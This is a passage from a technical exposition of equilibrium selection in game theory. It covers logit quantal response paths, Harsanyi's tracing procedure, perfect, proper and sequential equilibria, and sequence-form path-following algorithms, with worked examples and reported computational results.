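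Player 1 may even move away from B and then back towards it as λ rises. Suppose R gives player 2 a payoff of 0.9 instead of 0, so that the mistake does little harm to player 2 and remains common at higher λ. The probability of B falls to about 0.06 at λ ≈ 13, because player 2 still chooses R more than a fifth of the time. It then climbs back to 0.42 at λ = 50 and 0.499 at λ = 100.

If T's payoff is 1.001, there is no tie, and the probability of B does go to zero. The payoff difference never falls below 0.001, so λ times the difference grows without limit. But convergence is slow, and B still has a probability of 27 per cent when λ is 1,000.

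The same arithmetic applies to a tree with a single player, who chooses either Out, for a payoff of 1, or In, followed by G for a payoff of 1 or B for a payoff of 0. The player's later self plays the role of player 2 and slips with probability r. Under the agent version, the player chooses In with the probabilities in the last column of the table. In the limit, the player chooses In and Out with probability 1/2 each, although only Out is extensive-form perfect.

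In *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that limits of the standard logit path need not be normal-form perfect. They follow a modified path with explicit trembles, whose limits are normal-form perfect.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the noise is for. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe it as random elements in the payoffs that are "not removed in some limit". On that view the model describes people with a finite λ. At λ = 5, player 1 gives up about a third of one per cent of the payoff by choosing B half the time, and we would not expect real people to take care to avoid such a small loss. The objection has more force when theorists use the end of the path to say what fully rational players would do, because a rational player 1 has a reason to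 choose T and no reason to choose B.

### Counting the same choice twice

The path also depends on how the modeller lists the choices. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2010) uses a game from experiments by Goeree and Holt. Two players get $1.80 each if both choose High and $0.90 each if both choose Low. The column player can also take a safe $0.40, in which case the row player gets $1.60 from Low and nothing from High. The logit path leads both players to High, but if the safe option is listed twice, the path leads both to Low.

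Under uniform play, where the path starts, the second safe option makes the column player play safe half the time instead of a third of the time. Low's initial advantage for the row player rises from about 23 cents to 57.5 cents, and the row player moves to Low before the column player's preference for High can have much effect. Duplicates also affect the path in the normal form of the Out/In tree. Two of the plans choose Out and differ only in a move that never happens, so the path ends with In at probability ⅓. If those two plans are merged, the path ends with In at probability ½.

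Hilbe proves that a smooth theory cannot avoid this problem. Suppose the predicted probabilities vary differentiably with the payoffs and ignore duplicate columns. Take a table with three copies of a column, and raise one payoff slightly in the third copy only, or in both the second and the third. Both changes give the same distinct columns, so they must give the same prediction. For small changes, the effect of raising both payoffs is the sum of the separate effects, so raising the payoff in the second copy has no effect. The same holds for the other copies. Since the original table is equivalent to the one with three copies, its payoffs have no effect either, and the theory cannot even rank a strictly dominated strategy below the best one. Nash equilibrium avoids the problem because its best replies can change discontinuously with the payoffs.

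Removing identical columns before the calculation does not help much, since a small change to one payoff makes them different again. Hilbe accepts that logit equilibrium is useful for analysing a game whose form is already fixed, such as a laboratory game. He objects to using it in theory, where the researcher draws up the payoff table and nobody can say which of several equivalent tables is the true one.

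McKelvey and Palfrey treat this dependence as a prediction. Their version for game trees gives different answers for trees that differ only in ways rational players should ignore, and they report that it matches some experiments on such pairs of games. This is a good reply if the tree shows the choices as the players see them, but it doesn't help a theorist who has only the payoffs.

A related complaint is that if the payoff errors can follow any distribution, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in any normal-form game, as Haile and colleagues showed in 2008. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) reply in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that applied work assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every choice. The better of two choices is then always more likely, so noise cannot push cooperation above one half in a prisoner's dilemma.

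## When a path ends at a perfect equilibrium

The plain logit path can end at an imperfect equilibrium because one player's mistakes die out faster than the other player learns to guard against them. Other paths contain no mistakes. One is the best-known method for two-player games, which Lemke and Howson published in 1964. Herings and Peeters describe it as giving one player a bonus for a particular strategy and following the equilibria as the bonus shrinks to zero. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game gets a bonus for planning to fight. The entrant stays out, and the incumbent keeps its plan however small the bonus becomes, because the plan doesn't lower its payoff while nobody enters. The path ends at (Out, Fight), which relies on an empty threat.

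This failure depends on the tie between the incumbent's two plans. Herings and Peeters note that for generic payoff tables every Nash equilibrium is proper, and therefore perfect, so any path that ends at an equilibrium ends at a perfect one. But the normal form of a game tree has many ties, so the choice of path matters for sequential games.

### With two players, tracing amounts to trembling

In the tracing procedure, let p be the prior and x the players' current strategies. At time t, player i's payoff from choice a against opponent j is (1 − t)uᵢ(a, pⱼ) + t uᵢ(a, xⱼ). With only one opponent, expected payoffs are linear in that opponent's probabilities, so

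(1 − t)uᵢ(a, pⱼ) + t uᵢ(a, xⱼ) = uᵢ(a, (1 − t)pⱼ + t xⱼ).

Player i therefore chooses as if the opponent intended to play xⱼ but, with probability 1 − t, lost control and followed the prior instead. This is Selten's momentary insanity, with the prior as the unspecified psychological mechanism.

With the lapses included, the players' strategies are π = (1 − t)p + t x. If the prior p is completely mixed, π gives every choice a at least the probability (1 − t)p(a), which is positive until t reaches 1. It gives a choice more than that only if x uses it, and x uses only best replies to the other player's π. So π is an equilibrium of the perturbed game whose minimum probabilities are (1 − t)p(a). As t goes to 1, these minimums go to zero and π and x converge to the same strategies, which are by definition a perfect equilibrium.

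If the prior gives every choice positive probability, the incumbent in the entry game expects entry with positive probability at every t below 1, so it accommodates all along the path. In the T/B game of the previous section, B gives player 1 less than T only if player 2 mistakenly chooses R, so player 1 likewise chooses T until the end. If player 1 instead starts out certain that player 2 will choose L, T and B tie at every t, so nothing rules out B.

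Van den Elzen and Talman's 1991 algorithm for two-player games follows π directly. Because payoffs are linear, the path consists of straight pieces that a computer can follow exactly. In the Top/Bottom game from the section on the tracing procedure, the only equilibrium has Top at probability ⅔ and Left at ¾. Herings and Peeters start with Top at probability ⅘ and Left at ⅖. Both probabilities fall as t rises to ⅙, where player 2 becomes indifferent. Left then rises from ⅓ to ½ while t stays fixed. Next, Top falls further and Left rises until t = 7/12. There player 1 becomes indifferent, and Top rises from ⅓ to ⅔. Play has then reached the equilibrium and stays there until t = 1.

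The argument applies to the normal form of a two-player game tree, so it yields normal-form perfect equilibria. It does not apply to the agent normal form of a tree in which a player moves twice, because that form has at least three agents.

### With three players, everyone slips at once

Suppose player 1 faces players 2 and 3. In Harsanyi's mixture, player 2 chooses b and player 3 chooses c with probability

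(1 − t)p₂(b)p₃(c) + t x₂(b)x₃(c).

If each opponent instead lapsed independently, the probability would be

[(1 − t)p₂(b) + t x₂(b)] × [(1 − t)p₃(c) + t x₃(c)].

The first expression minus the second is

t(1 − t)[p₂(b) − x₂(b)][p₃(c) − x₃(c)].

This is positive when b and c are both mistakes, meaning choices that the prior makes more likely than the current strategies do. A single lapse replaces both opponents' strategies at once, so the chance of a double mistake shrinks in proportion to 1 − t. If the lapses were independent, it would shrink in proportion to (1 − t)².

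In the earlier game with plans A and B, the path can end at an equilibrium that is not perfect. Two players each have a right choice, which always pays them more than the wrong one. Plan A pays the third player 1 unless both of the others err, and plan B pays 1 unless exactly one of them errs. Suppose the prior gives each wrong choice probability 0.8. The first two players choose correctly from the start, so only the prior still contains errors. At time t, plan A fails with probability 0.64(1 − t) and plan B with probability 0.32(1 − t). The third player therefore prefers B at every t below 1, and the path ends at B. But B is not perfect, because plan A does better when errors are rare and independent. The same happens with any prior that gives each wrong choice a probability above ⅔.

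*A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2022) reports that, in games with more than two players, the tracing procedure can end at an equilibrium that isn't perfect. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory avoids this by tracing in games with uniform trembles and then letting the trembles go to zero. The limit of the resulting equilibria is perfect, whichever equilibria the tracing selects.

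Harsanyi was addressing a different question from Selten, but his mixture is not absurd as an account of reasoning, because a player who doubts her view of the other players as a whole has reason to hold correlated beliefs about them.

Cao and Dang's repair is to mix each opponent's strategy with the prior separately, inside the payoff function:

uᵢ(xᵢ, (1 − t)p₋ᵢ + t x₋ᵢ).

The two-player argument now holds for any number of players, because π is again an equilibrium of a perturbed game with minimum probabilities (1 − t)p(a). In the example, each of the first two players errs with probability 0.8(1 − t). The third player starts with plan B, switches to A at t = ⅙, when that probability has dropped to ⅔, and stays with A.

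### Building a smooth path

With separate mixing, the path ends at a perfect equilibrium, but it still has kinks wherever a choice starts or stops being used, and it may branch. Modern methods therefore add a smoothing term to the payoffs. From here on, s = 1 − t is the distance left to the real game, which falls from 1 to 0.

Cao, Chen and Dang (2024), in *A Variant of the Logistic Quantal Response Equilibrium*, built such a path from the logit formula. As Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, sets it out, each player i chooses a with a probability proportional to

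xᵢ⁰(a) exp(λ uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ)), where λ = (1 − c(s))/c(s) and c(s) = exp(1 − 1/s).

Here x⁰ is a completely mixed starting profile and c(s) is the weight of the smoothing term, a relative entropy that penalises departures from x⁰. The profile π contains the trembles: πⱼ(b) = (1 − sε)xⱼ(b) + sηⱼ(b), where the ηⱼ(b) are fixed positive numbers that add up to ε for each player. Without trembles, and with a uniform x⁰, this is the ordinary logit equilibrium.

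*A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* (2025) gives a general framework for methods of this kind. The steps for the logit variant are:

1. *Start from a game with one known solution.* At s = 1, c is 1 and λ is 0, so payoffs have no influence and everybody plays x⁰.
2. *Show that solutions connect the start to the end.* For s above 0, the smoothing term gives each player exactly one best reply, which changes continuously. At s = 0 a player may have many. A theorem that Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1974 extends Browder's to this case, and it guarantees a connected set of solutions from s = 1 to s = 0.
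3. *Rule out branches.* The equations have one more unknown than there are equations, since s is unknown too, so the solutions normally form curves. But curves can cross.
4. *Show that the limit is perfect.* This depends on how fast the smoothing vanishes.

The third step relies on the transversality theorem. The equation xy = 0 describes two lines that cross, but xy = 0.001, or any other nonzero number on the right, describes two separate smooth curves. More generally, the theorem shows that adding a small constant to each equation removes crossings for almost every choice of constants. Hou multiplies the constants by c(s)(1 − s), which is zero at both ends, so the starting point and the final game do not change. In the computations the constants are below 10⁻¹². The curve that leaves the only solution at s = 1 then cannot branch, return to its start or stop halfway, so it must run to s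 = 0.

### Smoothing must vanish faster than the trembles

The T/B game shows why the fourth step needs care. Suppose every choice has a tremble of 0.1s and both players start from equal probabilities. Player 1's payoff from T exceeds the payoff from B by the probability of R, including trembles, so player 1 chooses B with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ × that probability)). The last column excludes player 1's own trembles.

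| s | λ | Probability of R | λ × probability of R | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.187 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 3.48 | 0.067 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 9.31 | 0.030 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 53.6 | 0.020 | 1.07 | 0.26 |
| 0.15 | 288 | 0.015 | 4.32 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 8,102 | 0.010 | 81 | below 10⁻³⁵ |

Until s falls to 0.4, the path resembles the plain logit path, on which B becomes less likely and then more likely again. But the tremble keeps the probability of R at or above 0.1s. As s falls further, λ grows much faster than this minimum shrinks, so their product grows without limit and the probability of B goes to zero.

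With a slower schedule, such as c(s) = s, λ would be (1 − s)/s, and its product with 0.1s would tend to 0.1. Player 1 would then end up choosing B with probability 1/(1 + e^0.1), about 0.475. Trembles alone therefore don't rule out B. The smoothing must also vanish faster than the payoff differences that the trembles create.

Harsanyi's logarithmic tracing procedure has the same weakness if its parameter η stays fixed. The weights of the prior and the logarithmic term both shrink in proportion to 1 − t, so their ratio stays constant. In the T/B game, with η = 0.01 and a prior that gives R probability ½, player 1 still chooses B about 2 per cent of the time at the end of the path. This probability goes to zero only if η does too.

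A schedule such as c(s) = s² would be fast enough for the T/B game, but not for every game. Suppose there are three players, and B gives a lower payoff than T only if both of the others err. The trembles then make T's expected payoff higher by 0.1s × 0.1s = 0.01s². With c(s) = s², the product of λ and this difference tends to 0.01, and B keeps a probability of almost one half. With more players the difference can be even smaller, so no fixed power of s works for every game. The formula exp(1 − 1/s) works for all of them because it falls faster than every power of s as s goes to 0.

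In Hou's proof, players along the path fall short of a best reply to their trembling opponents by an amount of order c(s). Hou then uses an error bound to show that the distance from the path to the equilibria of the perturbed games shrinks faster than s. The path therefore has the same limits as those equilibria, and these limits are normal-form perfect.

This schedule is so steep that at s = 0.001 the smoothing weight is e⁻⁹⁹⁹, which is smaller than the smallest positive number a computer can represent in the usual double-precision format. Probabilities such as 10⁻³⁵ also make the logarithms in the equations hard to handle. Hou rewrites each probability as exp(1 − 1/y) and works with y, which is about 0.012 when the probability is 10⁻³⁵.

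### Following the curve by predictor and corrector steps

With three or more players the path is curved, and in general nobody can solve its equations exactly. Simplicial methods divide the space of strategies and times into small cells, replace the payoffs with linear approximations inside each cell, and follow the resulting path of straight segments exactly. Predictor-corrector methods follow the true curve approximately.

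In the A/B game, both players on the plain logit path choose A with the same probability P, which satisfies log(P/(1 − P)) = λ(8P − 7). At λ = 0, P is 0.5 and the curve's slope is −0.75. The predictor step follows the tangent, so for λ = 0.1 it guesses 0.5 − 0.075 = 0.425. The corrector step then holds λ at 0.1 and applies Newton's method, which uses the slope of the equation's error to estimate where the error is zero. One round gives 0.4076, which is correct to four decimal places. The computer then calculates a new tangent and repeats both steps.

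If the point predicted along the tangent violates the equations by 0.1√s or more, Hou's program shortens the step until the violation falls below that limit. The limit shrinks as the path nears the real game.

A program cannot just lower s at every step, because s may have to rise again. Suppose both players in the A/B game start with A at probability 0.9, and every choice has a tremble of 0.1s. Under the logit variant, s falls from 1 to about 0.61, where P is about 0.81. There is no nearby solution below that value of s, so the curve turns back. s then climbs to about 0.65 while P drops below 0.3, before falling towards 0. Path-following programs therefore measure progress by the length of the curve and treat s as one more unknown.

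### What each method guaranteed

In 2001, Herings and Peeters published the first method that made full use of the smoothness of payoffs for any number of players. They removed the kinks in the linear tracing path by a change of variables that describes each choice with a single number α. The choice's probability is α² if α is positive and 0 otherwise, and the amount by which its payoff falls short of the best reply's is α² if α is negative and 0 otherwise. When a choice drops out of use, α passes smoothly through zero, so they could follow the path with Hompack, an existing Fortran program. For almost all games and priors, the method reaches the equilibrium that the tracing procedure selects. It adds no trembles beyond those in the prior, so with three or more players the defect in Harsanyi's mixture carries over to the end point.

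Herings and van den Elzen had a simplicial method for the same path. It handles ties in every game but finds only an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no choice in use is worse than the best one by more than ε, which can be made as small as one likes. Even a small payoff error can matter for perfection. With trembles of 0.001, B in the T/B game is worse than T by only about 0.001, so a calculation that tolerates errors of that size can accept B.

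Several methods then aimed at perfect equilibria directly. Chen and Dang first developed a simplicial method for any number of players, according to *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2025). In *An extension of quantal response equilibrium and determination of perfect equilibrium* (2020), Chen and Dang then applied the logit formula to a perturbed game and constructed a smooth path from any completely mixed profile to a perfect equilibrium. The method performed comparably to the ordinary logit path in their numerical examples. But Hou and colleagues point out that the proof needs an assumption about the payoffs, and that another smooth method by Chen and Dang selects only an approximate perfect equilibrium.

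Cao and Dang removed these restrictions for the tracing procedure in 2022. They combined separate mixing with a quadratic penalty, which gives a unique starting point and a smooth path to an exact perfect equilibrium. They also added logarithmic and simplicial versions. Cao and colleagues did the same for the logit path in 2024. All these methods work on a payoff table, so applying them to a game tree requires first listing every complete plan.

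### What the starting point and the trembles still decide

Even when a path is guaranteed to end at a perfect equilibrium, which one it reaches can depend on the starting probabilities. In the A/B game, all three equilibria are perfect. Under the logit variant, the path leads to (B, B) from equal starting probabilities and to (A, A) when both players start by choosing A with probability 0.95.

The initial size of the trembles can affect which equilibrium the path reaches, even though the trembles vanish in the end. With trembles of 0.1s, the path that starts with A at 0.9 turns back at s ≈ 0.61 and ends at (B, B). With trembles of 0.01s, the same start leads to (A, A). At s = 1, the larger trembles reduce the probability with which each player expects the other to choose A from 0.9 to 0.82, which is below the ⅞ that makes A worthwhile, while the smaller trembles reduce it only to 0.892. In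 this example, a researcher who chose the tremble size for numerical convenience would also determine which equilibrium is selected.

In Selten's horse, the relative size of the trembles determines what player 3 plans to do, and the starting profile usually has no effect. When the trembles are equal, for example, the equilibria of the perturbed games have only one possible limit.

The tiny constants that rule out branches can also change which equilibrium the path reaches. In the contest where two people each choose to be tough or weak, almost any constants favour one player slightly. A path from equal probabilities then ends with one player tough and the other weak, instead of at the mixed equilibrium, so a number below 10⁻¹² determines who gives way. This violates Harsanyi and Selten's requirement that a symmetric game have a symmetric solution. A program that sets the constants at random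 may also give different answers on different runs.

Hilbe criticised the ordinary logit path for its sensitivity to duplicate choices, and the freedom to choose the start helps with this. If two choices are copies of each other, the modeller can split the starting probability and the tremble between them, and the path is the same as if there were only one. But the modeller must first recognise the copies, and near-copies still pose the same difficulty.

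Finally, trembles fixed in advance don't depend on how much payoff each mistake loses. In Myerson's matrix, a path with equal trembles that starts close enough to (Middle, Centre) ends there, although only (Top, Left) is proper. *Extensions of Harsanyi's Linear Tracing Procedure for Selecting a Proper Equilibrium*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, extends the linear and logarithmic procedures so that smooth paths from any chosen starting point lead to proper equilibria. These extensions would rule out (Middle, Centre) but would not settle the choice between (A, A) and (B, B), which are both proper.

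## Following the path in large game trees

A path that starts from a payoff table is of little use for most sequential games, because the table soon becomes too large to write down. In the chain store game with five towns, each earlier town can end with no entry, a fight or accommodation. The incumbent therefore has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 information sets and 2¹²¹ complete plans. Many of these plans differ only in choices that the incumbent's own earlier choices rule out. For example, an incumbent that fights in the first town needs no plan for what to do after accommodating there. Merging such plans gives the reduced normal form, in which the incumbent still has 2³¹ plans, about two billion.

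von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, worked with trees in which N nodes gave about 2 to the power √N reduced plans. At that rate, a tree with 400 nodes has about a million.

### Sequences instead of plans

A behaviour strategy is much smaller, since it has only one probability per choice. But when a player moves twice, the payoff contains products of that player's own probabilities. In the Out/In tree, a player who chooses In with probability p and then B with probability q gets 1 − pq, but the exact methods for two players need payoffs that are linear in each player's own variables. The sequence form makes the payoff linear by treating the probability of "In, then B" as a single variable. I. V. Romanovskii derived an equivalent form in a Soviet journal in 1962, but English-speaking researchers long overlooked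 it, and von Stengel and others developed the idea again in the 1990s.

A small tree from von Stengel and colleagues shows how it works. Ann chooses L or R, and after R she chooses S or T. After S, a fair coin determines which of Bob's two information sets comes next. At the first, Bob chooses a or b without knowing whether Ann chose L or S. At the second, he chooses c or d without knowing whether she chose S or T.

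A sequence is the list of a player's own choices on the way to some point in the tree. Ann's sequences are the empty one, L, R, RS and RT, and Bob's are the empty one, a, b, c and d. The payoffs are:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 11, 3 | 3, 0 | | |
| **RS** | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 2 | 12, 0 |
| **RT** | | | 6, 0 | 0, 1 |

The blank cells are pairs of sequences that cannot occur together. The payoffs after S are already weighted by the probabilities of the coin toss. For example, Ann gets 24 if the coin leads to Bob's second information set and he chooses d, so the table shows 12.

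A realization plan gives each sequence the probability that the player makes all the choices in it. Ann's plan x has to satisfy x(L) + x(R) = 1 and x(RS) + x(RT) = x(R), and no probability can be negative. If x(R) is 0.8 and x(RS) is 0.4, Ann chooses R 80 per cent of the time and then S half the time. Bob's plan y has to satisfy y(a) + y(b) = 1 and y(c) + y(d) = 1. A player's expected payoff is the sum over all cells of x × y × the payoff in the cell, and is linear in each player's own plan. Two mixed strategies with the same realization plan lead to every ending with the same probability, whatever the other players do, so using realization plans in place of mixed strategies does not change the game.

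The reduced normal form of this tree has only three rows and four columns, so the sequence form saves nothing here. But a player's number of sequences is one more than the total number of choices at their information sets, so it grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. In the chain store game with five towns, the incumbent has 243 sequences.

### Trembles on sequences

Normal-form perfection requires trembles over complete plans, which the sequence form does not list. In 2025, Hou and colleagues showed how to put the trembles on sequences instead. Each sequence gets a small minimum probability, and these minimums must add up in the same way as the probabilities. We therefore only need to choose minimums for the sequences after which the player never moves again, and can calculate the others by addition.

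In the game where Ann can stop or continue, Bob can then quit or go on, and Ann finally shares or spoils, suppose "continue, then spoil" has a minimum probability of 0.01 and "continue, then share" a minimum of 0.001. "Continue" then has a minimum of 0.011. If Ann wants to stop, she continues with exactly that probability, and once she has continued, she spoils with probability 10/11. Bob therefore does best to quit, as he did when the trembles were over whole plans.

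Hou and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, an equilibrium is normal-form perfect exactly when it is a limit of equilibria of games with such minimums. The proof uses the fact that a plan is a best reply if and only if every sequence in it is. In the perturbed game, a sequence that is not a best reply has only its minimum probability, which is at most ε. Any plan that contains it therefore has probability at most ε, as the definition of an ε-perfect profile requires. The proof of the converse starts from an ε-perfect profile and sets the minimum for each inferior sequence to its probability in that profile.

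### Two players: a path of straight pieces

In an equilibrium, every sequence either has probability zero or is as good as the best alternative. With two players, both the probabilities and the payoff shortfalls are linear, so finding an equilibrium is a linear complementarity problem. Carlton Lemke's 1965 algorithm for such problems moves from corner to corner along straight lines, much as the simplex method does in linear programming.

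Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and von Stengel applied Lemke's algorithm to the sequence form in 1996, but their version finds only one equilibrium, which may not be perfect. Von Stengel and colleagues let the user start from any pair of realization plans. Along the path, each player replies to a mixture of the opponent's starting plan, with weight s, and current plan, with weight 1 − s, as s goes from 1 to 0. This is the linear tracing procedure with the starting plan as the prior. If the starting plans give every sequence positive probability, the path ends at a normal-form perfect equilibrium, because in a two-player game the small weight left on the starting plans near the end of the path acts as a tremble.

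In the tree above, suppose the start gives every choice probability ½. Ann then expects 7 from L, 6 from RS and 3 from RT, so she chooses L, and Bob's best replies are a and c. Neither has a reason to switch as s falls, so the path is a single straight line to an equilibrium in which Ann gets 11 and Bob gets 3.

A different prior leads to a different equilibrium. Suppose Bob assigns probability 0.2 to L and equal probabilities to S and T after R, while Ann assigns probability 0.1 to a and equal probabilities to c and d.

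1. Ann begins with RS, which is worth 6 to her, and Bob with b and c.
2. As s falls, Ann becomes surer that Bob will choose c, so T gains on S. They are equally good when s reaches ⅔.
3. While s stays at ⅔, Ann shifts from S to T until she chooses S only one time in fifteen. Bob is then indifferent between c and d.
4. From there, both players mix until s reaches 0.

Ann ends up choosing R and then S with probability ⅓, and Bob chooses b, and c with probability ⅔. Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 7/3. Both equilibria are perfect, so a user who wants to find several equilibria has to try several starting points.

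Rounding errors can make Lemke's algorithm unstable, so von Stengel and colleagues computed with exact integers of any length. In their experiments, the algorithm took about as many steps as the system had rows, although it can take exponentially many on specially built examples. They typically solved games with several hundred nodes in less than a minute on computers available in 2000.

However, normal-form perfection is a weak guarantee for sequential games. In the game where Ann can share or spoil, suppose that at the start of the path Ann stops half the time, spoils 30 per cent of the time and shares 20 per cent, and Bob goes on half the time. Ann expects 2 from stopping and 1.5 from continuing and sharing, and Bob expects to lose 0.1 by going on. Ann therefore stops and Bob quits all along the path, which ends at (Stop, Quit), an equilibrium that is not even subgame perfect.

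*Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) refines the algorithm of Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel so that it finds a quasi-perfect equilibrium. The trembles are small minimum probabilities on sequences of moves, and they must leave a player's later choices free even after a slip. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 for "continue" but only 0.0001 for "continue, then spoil". Ann can then still share 99 per cent of the time after continuing by mistake, so Bob goes on, and Ann does better to continue.

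### Any number of players

With three or more players, a player's payoff involves products of several opponents' realization plans, so the path curves. Hou and colleagues (2025) give three smooth paths for this case and prove that, for almost any choice of the tiny constants that prevent branching, each path runs from the chosen starting plans to a normal-form perfect equilibrium.

All three paths have two stages, with s falling from 2 to 0. At s = 2, the total probability at each information set is fixed at its starting value and doesn't depend on the player's earlier choices. This separates the information sets from one another and makes the starting plans the only solution. Between s = 2 and s = 1 the ordinary constraints gradually take over, and between s = 1 and s = 0 the game approaches the real one. The methods differ mainly in this second stage:

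- The *logarithmic-barrier* method adds the logarithm of the amount by which each final sequence exceeds its minimum probability. The logarithm keeps the path above the minimums, and its weight vanishes faster than they do.
- *Linear tracing* mixes each opponent's realization plan with the prior separately, so the prior supplies the trembles. It has no smoothing term at this stage, and a change of variables removes the kinks.
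- *Logarithmic tracing* adds to this a logarithmic term that pulls the players towards choosing evenly at each information set.

Hou and colleagues tested the methods on random games with payoffs between −10 and 10, using 20 games for each setting and a random start for each game. In one family, three players take turns and each sees every earlier move except the last. A run failed if it exceeded a limit on steps or computing time. The table gives the median time, where at least half the runs succeeded, and the failure rate:

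| Moves, choices per move | Logarithmic barrier | Linear tracing | Logarithmic tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5, 2** | 8 s, 0% | 24 s, 5% | 10 s, 0% |
| **6, 2** | 40 s, 0% | 362 s, 20% | 46 s, 0% |
| **7, 2** | 212 s, 0% | 70% | 290 s, 25% |
| **8, 2** | 2,091 s, 20% | 95% | 2,661 s, 25% |
| **4, 3** | 25 s, 0% | 386 s, 25% | 30 s, 0% |
| **4, 4** | 214 s, 0% | 3,330 s, 40% | 252 s, 5% |
| **4, 5** | 2,237 s, 25% | 95% | 2,385 s, 30% |
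| **4, 6** | 80% | 100% | 95% |

According to the paper's text, the barrier method never failed in the tested games, but the results show failures in the three largest settings. These games are not large. The one with eight moves has 256 endings, and the barrier method took a median of 35 minutes on it.

The methods did much better in the other family, whose games have four players, chance moves and trees up to 40 moves deep. The barrier method solved every game, and the tracing methods failed at most 5 per cent of the time. The paper's claim that the barrier method consistently performs best doesn't hold here either, because linear tracing had the shorter median time in all four settings with four or more choices per move. With ten choices, for example, its median was 511 seconds, against 935 for the barrier method.

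A successful run is also limited evidence that a choice is optimal against trembles. The programs stopped when s fell below 10⁻⁴. The trembles were then only about as large as s, while the programs tolerated errors of about 0.03 in the equations. Newton's method usually leaves much smaller errors than the tolerance allows, but a tolerance this large can't by itself distinguish an optimal choice from one that is very slightly worse.

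### The logit path without the payoff table

In April 2026, Hou and colleagues did the same for the logit variant with explicit trembles from the previous section. Its smoothing term is a relative entropy over complete plans. If the starting profile randomises independently at each information set, this entropy can be computed without listing every plan. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the entropy splits into one term for each information set, weighted by the probability that the player's own choices lead there. The sequence form therefore gives exactly the same path as the payoff table.

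It also still behaves like the normal form. In Ann and Bob's game, suppose that after continuing, Ann starts out sharing and spoiling equally often. At precision λ she then shares with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4λg)), where g is the probability that Bob goes on, including his trembles. When Bob rarely goes on, she therefore chooses carelessly, as the incumbent did on the plain logit path.

The new tests used the same two families of random games, again with 20 games per setting. Hou and colleagues wrote the equations for the path in two equivalent ways and compared both with the original method, which works on the reduced normal form. With three players, five moves and two choices, the median time was about 8 seconds for each new version and 340 seconds for the original method. Each of the three methods failed in one of the 20 games. In every other setting, the original method failed in all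 20 games.

We can see why by counting plans. With five moves, the three players have 8, 32 and 4 reduced plans, so the old method has about as many unknowns as the new ones. But the old method goes through 8 × 32 × 4 = 1,024 cells each time it calculates payoffs, while the tree has only 32 endings. This probably explains most of the difference in time. With six moves, the third player alone has 1,024 plans. With eight moves, the second player has about two million, even though the three players have only 256 choices in total.

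The new methods also often failed in the largest games. With eight moves and two choices, the two versions failed 45 and 95 per cent of the time, and with four moves and five choices, 70 and 80 per cent. Both versions describe the same path, so the gap between 45 and 95 per cent comes only from how well each version's equations suit numerical computation. In the four-player family, both versions solved at least three-quarters of the games in every setting, including trees 50 moves deep, where the median times were about 10 and 12 minutes.

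The barrier method failed less often on three-player games of the same sizes, in 20 and 25 per cent of them. This does not show that its path is easier to follow, because the logit programs required errors near 10⁻¹⁶ at every step, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, and the random games were different.

### Proper equilibria

Miltersen and Sørensen's algorithm works only for two players. With more players, proper equilibria offer another way to avoid outcomes such as (Stop, Quit), since they lead to quasi-perfect play in every tree with the same normal form. But properness requires comparing every pair of plans, and there may be billions of pairs.

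The solution is to compare sequences by their maximal payoffs. A sequence's maximal payoff is the highest expected payoff from any plan that contains it, given the other players' strategies. In the tree with L and R, if Bob chooses each action with equal probability at both information sets, the maximal payoffs are 7 for L, 6 for R, 6 for RS and 3 for RT. *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (Hou, 2026) defines Nash equilibrium directly by requiring that no sequence in use have a lower maximal payoff than another. The path in that paper contains no trembles, so it guarantees only a Nash equilibrium.

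Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, apply the same comparison to mistakes. They require a sequence with a lower maximal payoff to be far less likely than one with a higher maximal payoff, and prove that this condition is equivalent to properness in the normal form. Zhang and colleagues independently reached a related result.

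Computing such equilibria requires trembles that depend on the ranking of the sequences, which is not known in advance. Hou and colleagues therefore set minimum probabilities for groups of sequences as well as for single ones. With three choices, for example, each choice might need a probability of at least ε², and any two together at least ε + ε². A player then does best by giving the worst choice ε² and the second-worst ε, so the players' own incentives produce the ranking. Smooth paths with logarithmic or entropy terms lead through these perturbed games, and the limits of the paths yield normal-form proper equilibria for any number of players.

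### Sequential equilibria

Computing a sequential equilibrium doesn't require the sequence form, because the definition treats each information set separately and a behaviour strategy is already compact. The difficulty is the sequence of vanishing trembles that consistency requires.

Cao and Dang use two small numbers, ε and γ, in their construction. Every choice has positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines all beliefs. A choice that is worse than another at the same information set by more than γ has a probability of at most ε. They first let ε go to zero with γ fixed, and then let γ go to zero. In the Out/In tree, In is slightly worse than Out while the player may still slip to B, but once that difference is smaller than γ, the player may choose either. Both choices therefore survive in the limit, whereas only Out would survive without γ.

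From this, Cao and Dang derive a system of polynomial equations and a smooth path to a sequential equilibrium. Along the path, each player solves a small problem with an entropy term at each information set. Turocy's path through agent quantal response equilibria is also meant to reach a sequential equilibrium, but Cao and Dang argue that it can have trouble reaching the desired accuracy. This is plausible because beliefs are ratios of probabilities that shrink exponentially as the players become more precise.

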